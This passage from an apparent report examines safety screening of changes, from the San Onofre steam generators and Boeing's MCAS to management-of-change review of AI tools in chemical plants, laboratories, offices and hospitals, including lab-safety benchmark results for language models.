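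People call a change "administrative" when it alters documents, staffing or calculations but involves no physical work on equipment. Examples include longer inspection intervals and a new way of calculating whether a pipe is strong enough. AI law has exemptions based on similar distinctions, such as the European Union AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

A change's danger depends on how it affects safeguards, but the four labels describe only how similar it is to what came before, how big it is, how long it lasts or what kind of work it involves. A screener needs to know which safeguards rely on the thing being changed and whether they will still work afterwards.

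### The nuclear rule: 10 CFR 50.59

The US nuclear rule on changes, 10 CFR 50.59, lets a reactor's operator change the plant or procedures described in its final safety analysis report without prior approval, within limits. The reactor's licence rests on this report, which describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there and the calculations showing that the safeguards would cope. The current text, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, defines a change by what it affects: a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. New calculations therefore count as changes, even when the equipment stays the same.

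The operator must obtain a licence amendment first if the change alters the technical specifications, which are the operating limits in the licence, or if it would do any of the following:

1. make an accident in the safety analysis more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of safety-important equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
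4. do the same for the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make possible a type of accident that the analysis does not cover;
6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the analysis does not cover;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
8. depart from the calculation methods in the analysis, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has approved the new method for that use.

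These tests concern a change's effects, so even a like-for-like or temporary change can fail them. They still require judgement, because the rule does not define "more than minimal". One inspector told the Inspector General that the threshold should be a specific number, and that two people could read the criteria in completely different ways. These remarks appear in *NRC OIG's San Onofre Inspection Quotes* (2014), a blog's compilation of passages from the inquiry. The operator makes the judgement and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

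Digital upgrades are a hard case for the rule. Suppose two safety pumps have separate analogue controllers, and the safety analysis assumes that if one pump stops, the other will keep running. The plant installs identical software on both. Each controller does its old job, perhaps more reliably, but a single programming error could now stop both pumps. Under the sixth criterion, that is a malfunction with a new result. The plant's operator would have to show that such an error is sufficiently unlikely, or that the analysis already covers the loss of both pumps. The rule also covers the staff actions and response times that the safety analysis assumes, so a new control-room screen that slows people down can also count as a change. NRC's *RG 1.187, Rev. 2* endorses, with additions, an appendix of industry guidance on how to apply the rule to digital controls.

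### San Onofre's steam generators

The San Onofre nuclear plant, on the Californian coast, had two working reactors, each with two steam generators. A steam generator is a heat exchanger, and these were six storeys tall. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. The tube walls keep the radioactive water in. By 2004 the tubes were wearing out, and the operator, Southern California Edison, planned to replace all four generators for about $680 million.

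Edison told the NRC in June 2006 that it would do so under 50.59. The new generators, from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones. Inside they were different, as NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), the report of a special inspection team, describes:

| | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes per generator | 9,350 | 9,727 |
| Tube material | Alloy 600 | Alloy 690, more resistant to cracking |
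| Tube wall | 0.048 inches | 0.043 inches |
| Support at the base | Central column | No column; a thicker base plate |
| Support at the top | Diagonal bars and vertical straps | V-shaped bars that rest on the tubes themselves |

Each difference had a sensible purpose. Removing the column, for example, was meant to prevent a pattern of wear that had occurred in generators of the old type.

Edison's screening identified three issues for full evaluation, all of them changes in calculation methods. In that evaluation, Edison therefore marked the first seven criteria, which deal with physical effects, "N/A" and answered "no" to the eighth, so nobody assessed the new tubes and supports against those seven. NRC specialists who read the form years later complained that it called the new materials "a vast improvement" without supporting the claim. They also thought Edison had departed from the guidance.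 Under that guidance, a change counts as adverse and goes to full evaluation if it needs a new analysis to prove the equipment still meets its requirements. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found at least 14 more method changes that the form did not list.

Three NRC inspectors examined the form in 2009, around the time installation began, and found no problem. The inspector assigned to it was doing roughly their second inspection of this kind and spent two or three days on the form.

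On 31 January 2012, a tube in one of the Unit 3 generators leaked after 11 months of service. The leak was about 75 gallons a day, half of what the licence allowed, and the estimated dose to the public was negligible. But fast-flowing steam had made tubes vibrate and rub against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. Mitsubishi's flawed computer model had not predicted this vibration, and the new supports did not prevent it. Staff classed the emergency shutdown as "planned" because a written procedure called for it, so they did not complete the formal review required for unplanned shutdowns. Neither reactor ran again, and Edison announced their permanent closure in June 2013.

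Edison argued that it had followed the rule, and the NRC largely agreed. The 2012 inspectors concluded that Edison had appropriately reviewed the major design changes, apart from a question about methods, and noted that such changes were common in replacement generators. They later recorded a minor violation because Edison had not properly justified switching from one stress-analysis program to another. The serious violation was of a different rule, on design control, because Edison had failed to verify the calculations of flow and vibration. NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2015) rejected a petition from the environmental group Friends of the Earth and held that Edison's "no amendment" conclusion was consistent with 50.59.

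Others in the agency disagreed. A former regional administrator called the generators "basically unlicensable" and thought reviewers of an amendment would certainly have questioned the steam content, which the design allowed to reach 95 per cent of the volume of the mixture around the tubes. No other plant exceeded 90 per cent. Fairewinds' *San Onofre Steam Generator Failures Could Have Been Prevented*, an outside critique, argued that seven of eight major design changes had each required an amendment. The Inspector General reached no verdict, but found no assurance that the 2009 inspectors had been right.

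Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, wrote for the NRC that the rule remained adequate and had no bearing on the underlying flaw. They argued that the rule is meant to decide who must approve a change, and that the operator should already have verified the design. They are right about the law. If the vibration model was wrong, an honest screener who relied on it would have answered "no" to every question about vibration. But their argument also implies that the form could not catch an error in the calculations behind it. An amendment would at least have put the 95 per cent figure in front of people who had not produced it. The NRC left the rule alone and began revising its inspection procedures to flag major modifications that might need expert review before start-up.

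### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some steep manoeuvres the engines added lift that pushed the nose up, which would have made the pilot's controls feel lighter than certification rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

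*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) cites minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting that record a worry that emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring more certification work and pilot training. The minutes also record a proposal to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moved the stabiliser. Airlines wanted pilots of earlier 737s to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if simulator training proved necessary.

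At first MCAS acted only when the wing met the air at a steep angle and the aircraft was pulling high g-forces. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where a stall can happen without high g-forces. Engineers removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move less than 5 degrees nose-down in total, so two uncorrected activations could use up nearly all the travel, and MCAS could act again even after the pilot had corrected it. Removing the g-force condition also removed a safeguard, because a single faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS on its own.

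Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", on the assumption that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A "catastrophic" rating, two steps higher, would have forbidden dependence on a single sensor. According to the House committee, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found in 2019 that the simulator tests behind the rating had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

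The stronger version of MCAS did not trigger a complete new assessment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told *The New York Times* in 2019 that this was because the change did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which the agency considered to be high-speed cruise. This screening decision was based on when in the flight the software acted, even though the software could now do far more and took less to activate. Meanwhile, FAA staff responsible for pilot training had agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual without knowing about the low-speed version.

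Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing maintained that it had followed the certification process and that an existing emergency procedure would stop the stabilizer movement. Indonesian investigators also blamed a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor and poor maintenance for the first crash. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the more senior of them the following year. To the extent that the FAA was deceived, a better form for classifying changes would not have been enough to ensure a proper review.

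Congress changed certification law in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must now give the FAA details of any system that changes the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail, and must report later changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The Act also directed the FAA to require a system safety assessment, based on realistic pilot response times, for each significant design change to an existing type of airliner, and an updated assessment for each significant change after that. These requirements directly address the 2016 episode, but someone at the FAA must still decide which changes are significant.

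### Most routine changes are routine

A plant manager could fairly object that nearly all changes labelled routine are harmless. According to the Inspector General, 53 American plants had replaced their steam generators under 50.59 since 1989. The NRC's former head of reactor regulation said that the agency had not had an issue with those replacements, and argued that many more problems would have come to light if the process were broken.

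Most changes labelled "routine" are harmless, but that is weak evidence that screening works. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 changes, of which 10 are dangerous. Its screeners catch eight of the ten and also send 40 harmless changes for review. They label the other 952 routine and are right about 950 of them, or 99.8 per cent, yet they have missed a fifth of the dangerous changes. If they had caught none of the ten, about 99 per cent of their "routine" labels would still have been right.

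Plants could ask better questions about every change and have someone from outside the department recheck the answers for a random sample of changes classed as routine. This would take less work than fully reviewing all 952.

Hindsight is a stronger objection, particularly for San Onofre. The former deputy regional administrator who thought an amendment had been necessary based that view on what the NRC knew in 2013, and declined to say what it could have known in 2009. Atomic Insights' *San Onofre steam generators*, a blog post, defends the designers as a skilled team whose choice had consequences they did not foresee. Even so, a reviewer in 2009 could have found the unsupported claims of improvement and the 14 unlisted methods, whether or not this would have exposed the vibration.

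The MCAS case depends much less on hindsight. The 2012 simulator result and the 2013 minutes predate the first crash by years. Nobody needed an accident to see that software with four times the authority and one fewer condition for activating was a different system from the one Boeing had assessed.

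## AI tools in chemical plants and scientific laboratories

In chemical plants, OSHA's management of change (MOC) rule can apply directly to AI tools. The rule neither mentions nor exempts AI, so the test is whether a tool changes chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities.

*Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety* (Sutton, 2026) reports that plants are adopting AI at an accelerating rate for predictive maintenance, anomaly detection, operator support and document analysis. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), collected 247 uses of AI from HSE staff and an anonymous survey in late 2024. About a quarter of the uses generated health and safety documents, such as risk assessments. Under a broader classification, 21 per cent controlled plant or equipment.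 Survey respondents volunteered, mostly through LinkedIn, so these shares describe the sample and not British industry.

### Five tools and the five categories

OSHA's published examples of MOC failures come from its refinery inspections and do not include AI tools, so the answers in this table are inferences from how the agency has treated similar changes. Installing a tool and acting on its output are separate questions because a plant may need a review for only one of them.

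| Tool | Installing it | Acting on its output |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop optimiser that moves set points | Needs MOC | Needs MOC only outside the reviewed limits |
| Alarm prioritiser | Needs MOC if it hides or delays alarms; arguable if it only sorts them | Covered by the review of the tool, until someone changes how it ranks alarms |
| Model that lengthens inspection intervals | Arguable | Needs MOC, unless the plant has already reviewed the method that sets the intervals |
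| Language model that drafts operating procedures | Arguable | Needs MOC if the draft changes what operators do |
| Tool used to justify fewer operators | Depends on the tool | Needs MOC if the smaller crew affects how the plant carries out its procedures |

A closed-loop optimiser reads the plant's instruments and adjusts its set points (target values for variables such as temperature and flow) without waiting for a person. Craig's *Bots and Brains*, a set of slides from a safety consultancy, gives the example of a system that runs a distillation column and continually adjusts its heating and liquid flows. Connecting an optimiser like this changes the technology of the process, so the employer clearly needs a management of change (MOC) review.

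Reviewing every adjustment an AI tool makes after installation would be impractical. OSHA requires a management of change (MOC) review when an operating parameter goes outside the range in the plant's process safety information, which implies that movement inside the range is normal operation. This rule is adequate only if the plant can safely use the whole range. Suppose a vessel has a safe upper limit of 172 °C and operators have always kept it at about 158 °C. If the cooling fails and the temperature rises by half a degree a minute, they have 28 minutes to restore cooling before the vessel reaches the limit. If an optimiser holds the vessel at 169.5 °C to increase output, they have only five minutes, even though the set point is within the permitted range. The reviewer therefore needs to ask where in the range the tool will operate, and may have to set narrower limits for it.

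Some of the systems in the HSE study set fill-level limits dynamically. This is harder to call normal operation, because the tool changes the limit itself.

An alarm prioritiser ranks alarms so that operators see the most urgent first. It may well improve safety where there are too many alarms to follow. But even one new alarm set point needs a management of change (MOC) review, and a tool that hides or delays alarms could have a similar effect on hundreds at once, so it clearly needs a review too. It is arguable whether a tool needs one if it only sorts the list and leaves every alarm visible and audible. Its supplier could point out that no alarm has changed, but operators who work down the sorted list will respond to an upset in a different order, which in practice makes the list part of the operating procedure.

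As with the planner's scheduling tool, a plant needs MOC before it adopts a longer interval from a model. This is arguable if the plant's written procedure gives a method for calculating intervals instead of a fixed number of years. A new interval calculated with the approved formula follows that procedure, so the change that needs review is replacing the formula with a learned model. A plant that overlooked that replacement could lengthen hundreds of intervals without filling in an MOC form.

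Even if the method were approved, the process safety management (PSM) standard would still require inspection intervals to be consistent with manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice. OSHA cites an industry code, API 570, under which plants measure the thickness of the most hazardous class of piping at least every five years. Lengthening the interval from three years to five also reduces the number of readings of a pipe over fifteen years from five to three, so the plant will discover the model's errors later.

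Operating procedures are one of the five categories, so a plant needs MOC if a language model's draft changes what operators do. A new layout for the same steps probably does not need it, but someone has to confirm that the steps are the same. Whether buying the tool needs MOC is arguable, because the purchase changes who writes the procedures but has not yet changed the procedures themselves. A missing step in an emergency shutdown procedure can be harder to spot than a wrong one. A draft may also be too general. OSHA warns that company-wide "boiler-plate" inspection procedures may lack hazard information that a particular process needs. Operators are well placed to check a draft because they are often the first to realise that a procedure is unrealistic.

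An AI tool used to justify a smaller crew is hard to screen because the software and the staff cut may be submitted on separate forms. If an AI assistant takes over record-keeping and routine checks, for example, managers may conclude that three operators can do the work of four. That may be true on an ordinary shift, but if the emergency procedure requires one person at the control board and three to close valves by hand, three operators can't carry it out. Under OSHA's 2009 memorandum on organisational change, that cut needs management of change (MOC). The harder case to screen is a crew that can still perform every written procedure but gets less practice. Craig and respondents to the HSE survey both list loss of skill among the dangers of relying on AI, but neither source measures it.

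A plant may also install an optimiser that only makes suggestions, which an operator accepts or rejects, and then let it act alone six months later. The plant buys nothing new and perhaps changes one setting, but it removes the operator's check. This change needs its own management of change (MOC) review, even if the installation had one.

### Why learning systems strain the rule

A management of change (MOC) review compares the plant before and after a change. This suits a valve, whose design stays the same until somebody replaces it. But retraining, drift in input data or a supplier update can change an AI tool's behaviour without changing the equipment list.

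A model that has been retrained, or fitted again on newer data, is easy to mistake for a replacement in kind because it keeps the same name and purpose and often has a better average score. Suppose a model predicts how fast 1,000 pipes corrode and is wrong by 0.05 millimetres a year on each. After retraining, the error falls to 0.03 on 980 pipes but rises to 0.5 on the other 20. The average error falls to about 0.04, so the new version passes any specification for average accuracy that the old one met, but those 20 pipes may be much thinner than the plant's records suggest.

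Drift is a gradual change in the data a model receives. A refinery might start buying oil from a different field, or a temperature sensor might begin to read three degrees low. The model is still the one the reviewers approved, but its outputs are less reliable. Switching oil may itself require a management of change (MOC) review, because it changes the process chemicals. An ageing sensor will not trigger a review, because nobody has decided to change anything. The plant can catch that kind of drift only by continuing to check the model against independent measurements.

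Suppliers can update a model that runs on their own servers, and the plant may not notice. Some buyers don't know what kind of system they have. In the HSE data, respondents could not identify the type of AI behind 23.5 per cent of the uses of computer vision, which detects people and objects in camera footage. Buyers who don't know this are unlikely to have asked the supplier for notice of new versions.

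Plants have long managed retuned controllers and drifting instruments with limits, calibration and MOC, but changes to a learned model are much harder to inspect. A common type of industrial controller has three adjustable numbers, which a reviewer can compare with the old ones. Retraining can alter millions of numbers, and comparing them gives almost no idea of how the tool will behave, so the reviewer has to test its behaviour. In a presentation that does not necessarily reflect HSE policy, HSE scientist Chambers (2025) argues that two established hazard analysis methods, HAZOP and FMECA, suit conventional software with predictable outputs but miss drift and dependence on training data. Chambers proposes adapted versions of both.

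A plant that retrains a model every night can't hold an MOC review for each new version. It could freeze the model between reviews and treat each new version as a change, which fits the rule but gives up some of the benefit of frequent retraining. Alternatively, it could review the retraining process once, with fixed limits on the outputs and a set of tests that every version must pass. This is more practical, but it is uncertain whether OSHA would accept it. Paragraph (l) requires the employer to address the safety impact of a change before making it, and nobody would know at the time of the review how later versions would behave.

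### Guidance from regulators and industry bodies

British law requires safety review in more cases than the PSM standard does. According to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), HSE set out its position in January 2026. It requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and controls that reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The duty comes from legislation that sets goals without prescribing methods or technologies, so an employer doesn't have to match a scheduling tool to one of the PSM standard's five categories. The employer must still recognise that the tool affects safety, however, and under either system may not do so when the tool is presented as an efficiency upgrade.

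HSE plans to publish new, more specific guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI. It has also examined the use of AI in process safety at sites with major accident hazards, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI lists SAFEHAZ, an HSE project on high-hazard environments, among the projects it funds. Another HSE project is about how people's performance in such industries changes when they leave more of their thinking to AI, which is directly relevant to smaller crews.

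In the United States, chemical industry bodies have put AI on their conference programmes. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS, 2026) lists a global conference on process safety and big data among its 2025 events. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers included a tutorial on generative AI and a talk about an AI tool for analysing incidents in the draft programme of its next process safety congress. Such events may help engineers understand the tools, but a conference programme does not determine which AI changes need management of change (MOC).

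Some respondents to the HSE survey followed two general documents from standards bodies, ISO/IEC 23894:2023, on managing risk from AI, and ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, on AI in systems that perform safety functions. The second is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements.

Chambers and colleagues describe an organisation that checked an AI tool's outputs and limited its use in place of a formal review. An anonymous respondent used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write safety documents, and rated the system fully operational. Managers checked every document, and the organisation kept the tool away from high-risk operations. The entry for assurance, the work of establishing that a system is safe and robust, was "N/A", so the organisation reported no assessment of the tool itself.

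The respondent said the tool was over 90 per cent accurate but did not define accuracy. If this meant that each step had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, a 40-step procedure would be entirely right about 1.5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would be entirely right about 67 per cent of the time. Safety therefore depended mostly on the managers' check, and they would be tempted to check less because the tool saved time.

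### The OSHA laboratory standard

Most scientific laboratories fall outside the PSM standard, but OSHA has had a separate laboratory standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450, since 1990. It covers laboratories that use hazardous chemicals on a small scale, in containers that one person can handle easily and safely, and excludes commercial production.

The employer must write a chemical hygiene plan that covers safe working procedures, protective equipment, training and fume hood checks. The employer must also appoint someone to run the plan, and must review it at least once a year. For particularly dangerous substances, such as carcinogens, the plan must provide extra protection where appropriate. This requirement depends on the substance, so it applies whether a person designed the experiment or an AI tool suggested it.

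The nearest equivalent to an MOC trigger is the requirement that the plan state which operations, procedures or activities need approval from the employer, or someone the employer designates, before work starts. But the employer decides what goes on the list. The standard doesn't mention procedures drafted by a language model or robots that run unattended overnight, so laboratories might differ on whether these need approval.

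Suppose a chemist asks a language model for a quicker way to purify a product, and it suggests a different solvent. In a covered process, a new solvent is a change in process chemicals and needs MOC. In the laboratory, it needs approval only if the plan says so. The difference is reasonable because research laboratories exist to try new things, and requiring approval for every new idea would stop the work. A practical compromise is to approve a range of substances, quantities and temperatures in advance and require fresh approval for anything outside that range. The difficulty, as with the optimiser in the chemical plant, is that someone has to make sure the entire range is safe.

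### How language models score on laboratory safety

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame in which over 10 per cent regularly used language models for experimental design and details. More than 30 per cent had at least moderate trust in the models' suggestions.

The same team tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions based on OSHA's safety protocols, and on 404 written laboratory scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 86.55 per cent of the text-only questions right. The scenarios were harder because the model had to list the hazards without options to choose from, and no model reached 70 per cent on them. Models did best at covering common hazards, averaging 70 per cent, and worst at describing what a worker might do wrong, averaging 53 per cent. They also tended to overemphasise a few dramatic hazards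 and neglect others.

GPT-4o-mini came first in the hazard test with 67.85 per cent, ahead of the larger GPT-4o, apparently because it wrote longer lists and so had more chances to match the expected answers. When Zhou and colleagues made every model name the same number of hazards, GPT-4o overtook it, so a laboratory that chose its assistant by the original score would have been rewarding longer lists.

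Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *LABSHIELD*, came closer to real work by photographing a workbench, a fume hood and a sink through a robot's cameras and devising 164 tasks with safety criteria based on the laboratory standard. The models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In a second, more open-ended test, they had to identify the hazards, explain them and write a plan. For moderately dangerous tasks, the right response was to stop and alert a person, and for the most dangerous it was to refuse. The table gives results, as percentages, for people and for three of the more than 30 models.

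| | Multiple choice | Open test, overall | Plans that passed | Correct risk rating on the more dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 | 85.4 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 42.1 | 77.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 41.5 | 72.1 |

The models' scores fell much more than people's did when they had to find the hazards themselves, partly because the models had trouble recognising what was in the scene. GPT-5.2 scored 91.5 per cent on multiple-choice questions about reasoning but 69.3 per cent on questions about what was in the scene. In the open test, it found about 70 per cent of the unsafe features that human annotators had marked, but fewer than half of the features it listed were ones they had marked. An assistant like that would raise many false warnings, and people who get many false warnings start to ignore them.

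These tests provide fairly strong evidence that a good score on multiple-choice questions is a poor guide to safe planning. The scores are already out of date. Zhou and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4o period, and developers have since replaced the models in the table too, so current models may do considerably better. The second study may also be biased, because GPT-5.2 generated many of the candidate tasks from examples by human experts. Neither benchmark measures how often a laboratory that uses a model has an accident, with or without a person checking the model's advice.

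### Safeguards for automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, AI software chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. There may be nobody at the bench to notice a strange smell or a cracked flask. According to *PREVENT* (2025), the usual laser ranging and force sensors on a moving robot can't detect small hazards such as a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a spill.

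Several groups have proposed safeguards that do not depend on the AI's judgement. The most detailed design is *Safe-SDL* (2026), from a group of Chinese research institutes. It starts with an operational design domain, a written set of limits within which the laboratory may run by itself, such as maximum temperatures, incompatible chemicals and areas a robot arm must not enter. Before each action, the software logs the request, locks the equipment and simulates the action on a digital twin, a computer model updated with sensor readings. It then checks the simulated result against the limits, and the robots act only if the result passes.

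A further layer corrects the AI's commands while the equipment is running. If a vessel must stay below 80 °C, for example, the controller limits the rise in its temperature T each minute to a fixed fraction γ of the remaining margin, or γ × (80 − T). With γ = 0.1, the limit is 1 degree a minute at 70 °C and 0.1 degrees a minute at 79 °C, so the vessel approaches 80 °C ever more slowly and never crosses it. The controller passes on commands that meet the limit unchanged and replaces any other with the closest command that does.

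The guarantee holds only if the controls have enough influence on whatever they must keep safe, which *Safe-SDL* assumes. When a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system removes it, no available command will keep the temperature down. The sensor also has to measure the right thing, unlike the one in a stagnant pipe at CONDEA Vista. Like the specification for a replacement in kind, the limits cover only what someone has listed, so a dangerous combination of chemicals that nobody listed will pass the check.

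*Safe-SDL* also proposes six levels of autonomy, from full human control to a theoretical level with none. A laboratory would need a long record without incidents, typically hundreds of successful operations, before moving from human monitoring of every run to autonomy within fixed limits. After an incident, it would automatically return to a lower level. Hundreds of operations are enough to expose frequent faults but not rare ones. A system that failed on average once in every 100 runs would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 without a failure.

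Other designs build on this one. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) turns limits on container volumes, stirring speeds and chemical compatibility into automatic checks before each run. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) sets out a common format for instrument calls, robot movements and safety constraints. This proposal is still a design with a plan for testing, and it does not cover safety certification. It requires the system to shut down safely when it encounters an unknown reaction or a complete sensor failure.

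*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a system that restarts experiments by itself after most unexpected faults, because these are usually temporary, such as a sensor that briefly stops responding. It does not restart after faults that would recur, such as a configuration error, and if the same fault happens twice in a row, it stops and calls for a person. This seems sensible for a lost connection, but it also allows one automatic restart after a type of fault nobody foresaw. A stricter laboratory could follow the Chemical Safety Board's advice to review abnormal situations, and restart automatically only after faults on an approved list.

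AI can also serve as a safeguard. *Chemist Eye* (2025) uses a model that interprets images to check whether people are wearing protective equipment and to look for accidents and fires. A laboratory that used such a system to keep fewer people on duty would be relying on it as a safeguard, and would need to know how often it misses a fire.

### Accidents and AI tools

The study for HSE reports no accidents caused by an AI tool, but it asked respondents about benefits and risks and did not collect accident records. Zhou and colleagues mention the 2023 explosion of an ethanol pipeline at GMFC Labs in Visakhapatnam, India, but only to illustrate how severe such accidents can be. They attribute the explosion to static electricity and other conventional factors. The case for reviewing AI tools in these settings therefore rests on test results, users' concerns and how the tools work, not on a record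 of accidents.

An AI tool's part in an accident could easily go unnoticed. If a pipe bursts because the plant inspected it too rarely, investigators will find the overdue inspection fairly quickly. They will find the model behind it only if they ask how the planner chose the interval and the plant kept the version of the model that produced it. Zhou and colleagues quote American totals of 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries from accidental chemical releases between April 2020 and July 2024, but these totals do not give the causes of the accidents. HSE intends to consult on changes to Britain's accident-reporting regulations, which would be an opportunity to add a question about AI.

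## AI tools in offices, software teams and hospitals

OSHA's management of change rule rarely applies to offices, software companies and hospitals, but these workplaces have other approvals. A finance department checks that a purchase fits the budget, a security team checks whether outsiders could break in, and a privacy officer checks what happens to personal data. A tool can pass all three checks and still make a task more dangerous, because none of them covers what happens to people when the tool's output is wrong.

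### Five routes into an organisation

At a firm that maintains lifts in blocks of flats, for example, office staff never work on the lifts, but they read residents' fault reports and decide which ones need an engineer the same day. If staff leave a report of a door closing on people until the next week, someone may get hurt. AI could enter this office in five ways. The table shows the typical approvals for each, though a careful firm might do more.

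| Route | What happens at the lift firm | Approval it meets | Safety question nobody asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software purchase | The firm buys a tool that sorts fault reports by urgency | Budget, security, privacy | How often will it rank a dangerous fault as routine, and who would notice? |
| Feature the supplier switches on | The email program starts to summarise long messages | Often none, because the firm approved the program years ago | Which decisions will staff now make from the summary alone? |
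| Staff use of their own tools | A planner asks a public chatbot to shorten an inspection checklist | None | Which checks did it remove, and did an engineer agree? |
| Pilot that never ends | One depot tries the sorting tool free for three months and still uses it a year later | Privacy, perhaps security | Who decides whether it is safe enough to keep? |
| Supplier's model update | The supplier replaces the model behind the sorting tool | None, or a notice to the IT department | Does the new version still rank the dangerous faults as urgent? |

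A purchase is the easiest of these routes to catch, because somebody has to fill in a form before the firm can pay. A free pilot avoids even that budget check. The last route needs no decision by anyone at the firm. Britain's duty to assess risks would still apply, but somebody would have to notice that an email summary can affect safety.

Health authorities in England have recognised most of these routes. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, warns in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) that a supplier may launch a product without a medical purpose and later add functions that give it one. In July 2026, the head of the MHRA and a director of NHS England, which runs the National Health Service (NHS) in England, wrote to hospital chief executives about AI note-writing tools. Their letter, *Medical device regulation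 for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), tells boards to review any change in what such a product does and to secure contract rights to manage those changes, including "at AI model update milestones". An ordinary office could ask for the same rights, but a small customer of a large software company is unlikely to get them.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also limits pilots to four months and states that a pilot does not exempt the supplier from compliance. As with temporary changes at refineries, someone has to check that the pilot has stopped.

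### What the surveys measured

The largest recent survey of AI use at work is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. It surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 32,000 of them were workers, and 58 per cent of these said they intentionally used AI in their jobs, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

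Almost half admitted to using AI inappropriately, which TechInformed describes as breaching company policy, for example by uploading sensitive information to public tools such as ChatGPT. This covers more than unapproved software, because an employee can also misuse a tool that the employer has approved. If "almost half" refers only to workers who use AI, the share of all workers is a little over a quarter.

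Other answers in the same study bear more directly on safety. The New Times reported that 66 per cent relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 per cent had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Only 40 per cent said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. The true share of workplaces with a policy may be higher, because some people won't know that theirs has one. Inappropriate use may also be more common than reported, because some people may have hidden their own. KPMG sells advice on managing AI and benefits from results that show a need for it, though a university led the research. The answers don't show how many of the mistakes could have hurt anyone.

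It is harder to find out how many employers assess a tool before they introduce it. The closest official figure comes from *ESENER 2024*, a survey of over 41,000 workplaces in 30 European countries by the European Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. The agency questioned the person at each workplace who knew most about how it manages health and safety. EU-OSHA's *Prolonged sitting, psychosocial risks and digitalisation top workplace safety and health concerns* reports that 43 per cent of workplaces covered digital technologies in their risk assessments. The share was above 60 per cent in Spain and Slovenia.

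That 43 per cent covers digital technologies in general, not just AI, and may include workplaces that added a technology to their risk assessment years after installing it. The survey also covers only risks to workers, such as sore backs and a faster pace of work. A lift firm could assess its office computers thoroughly for those risks and never consider the resident whose fault report the software ranked too low. The share of workplaces that review an AI tool's effect on other people's safety before using it is therefore probably well below 43 per cent, though the survey can't show by how much.

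*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software. After workers adopted AI tools, their time on email, messaging and chat more than doubled, and their time for focused work fell by 9 per cent. If this is right, a business case based on the hours an AI tool saves may leave out the hours it adds elsewhere. But people who adopt AI may have been taking on busier jobs anyway, and ActivTrak has a commercial interest in managers worrying about how employees spend their time.

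### The Amazon outages

The best-documented dispute about AI tools in a software team concerns Amazon, which builds AI coding tools and has pushed its own engineers to use them.

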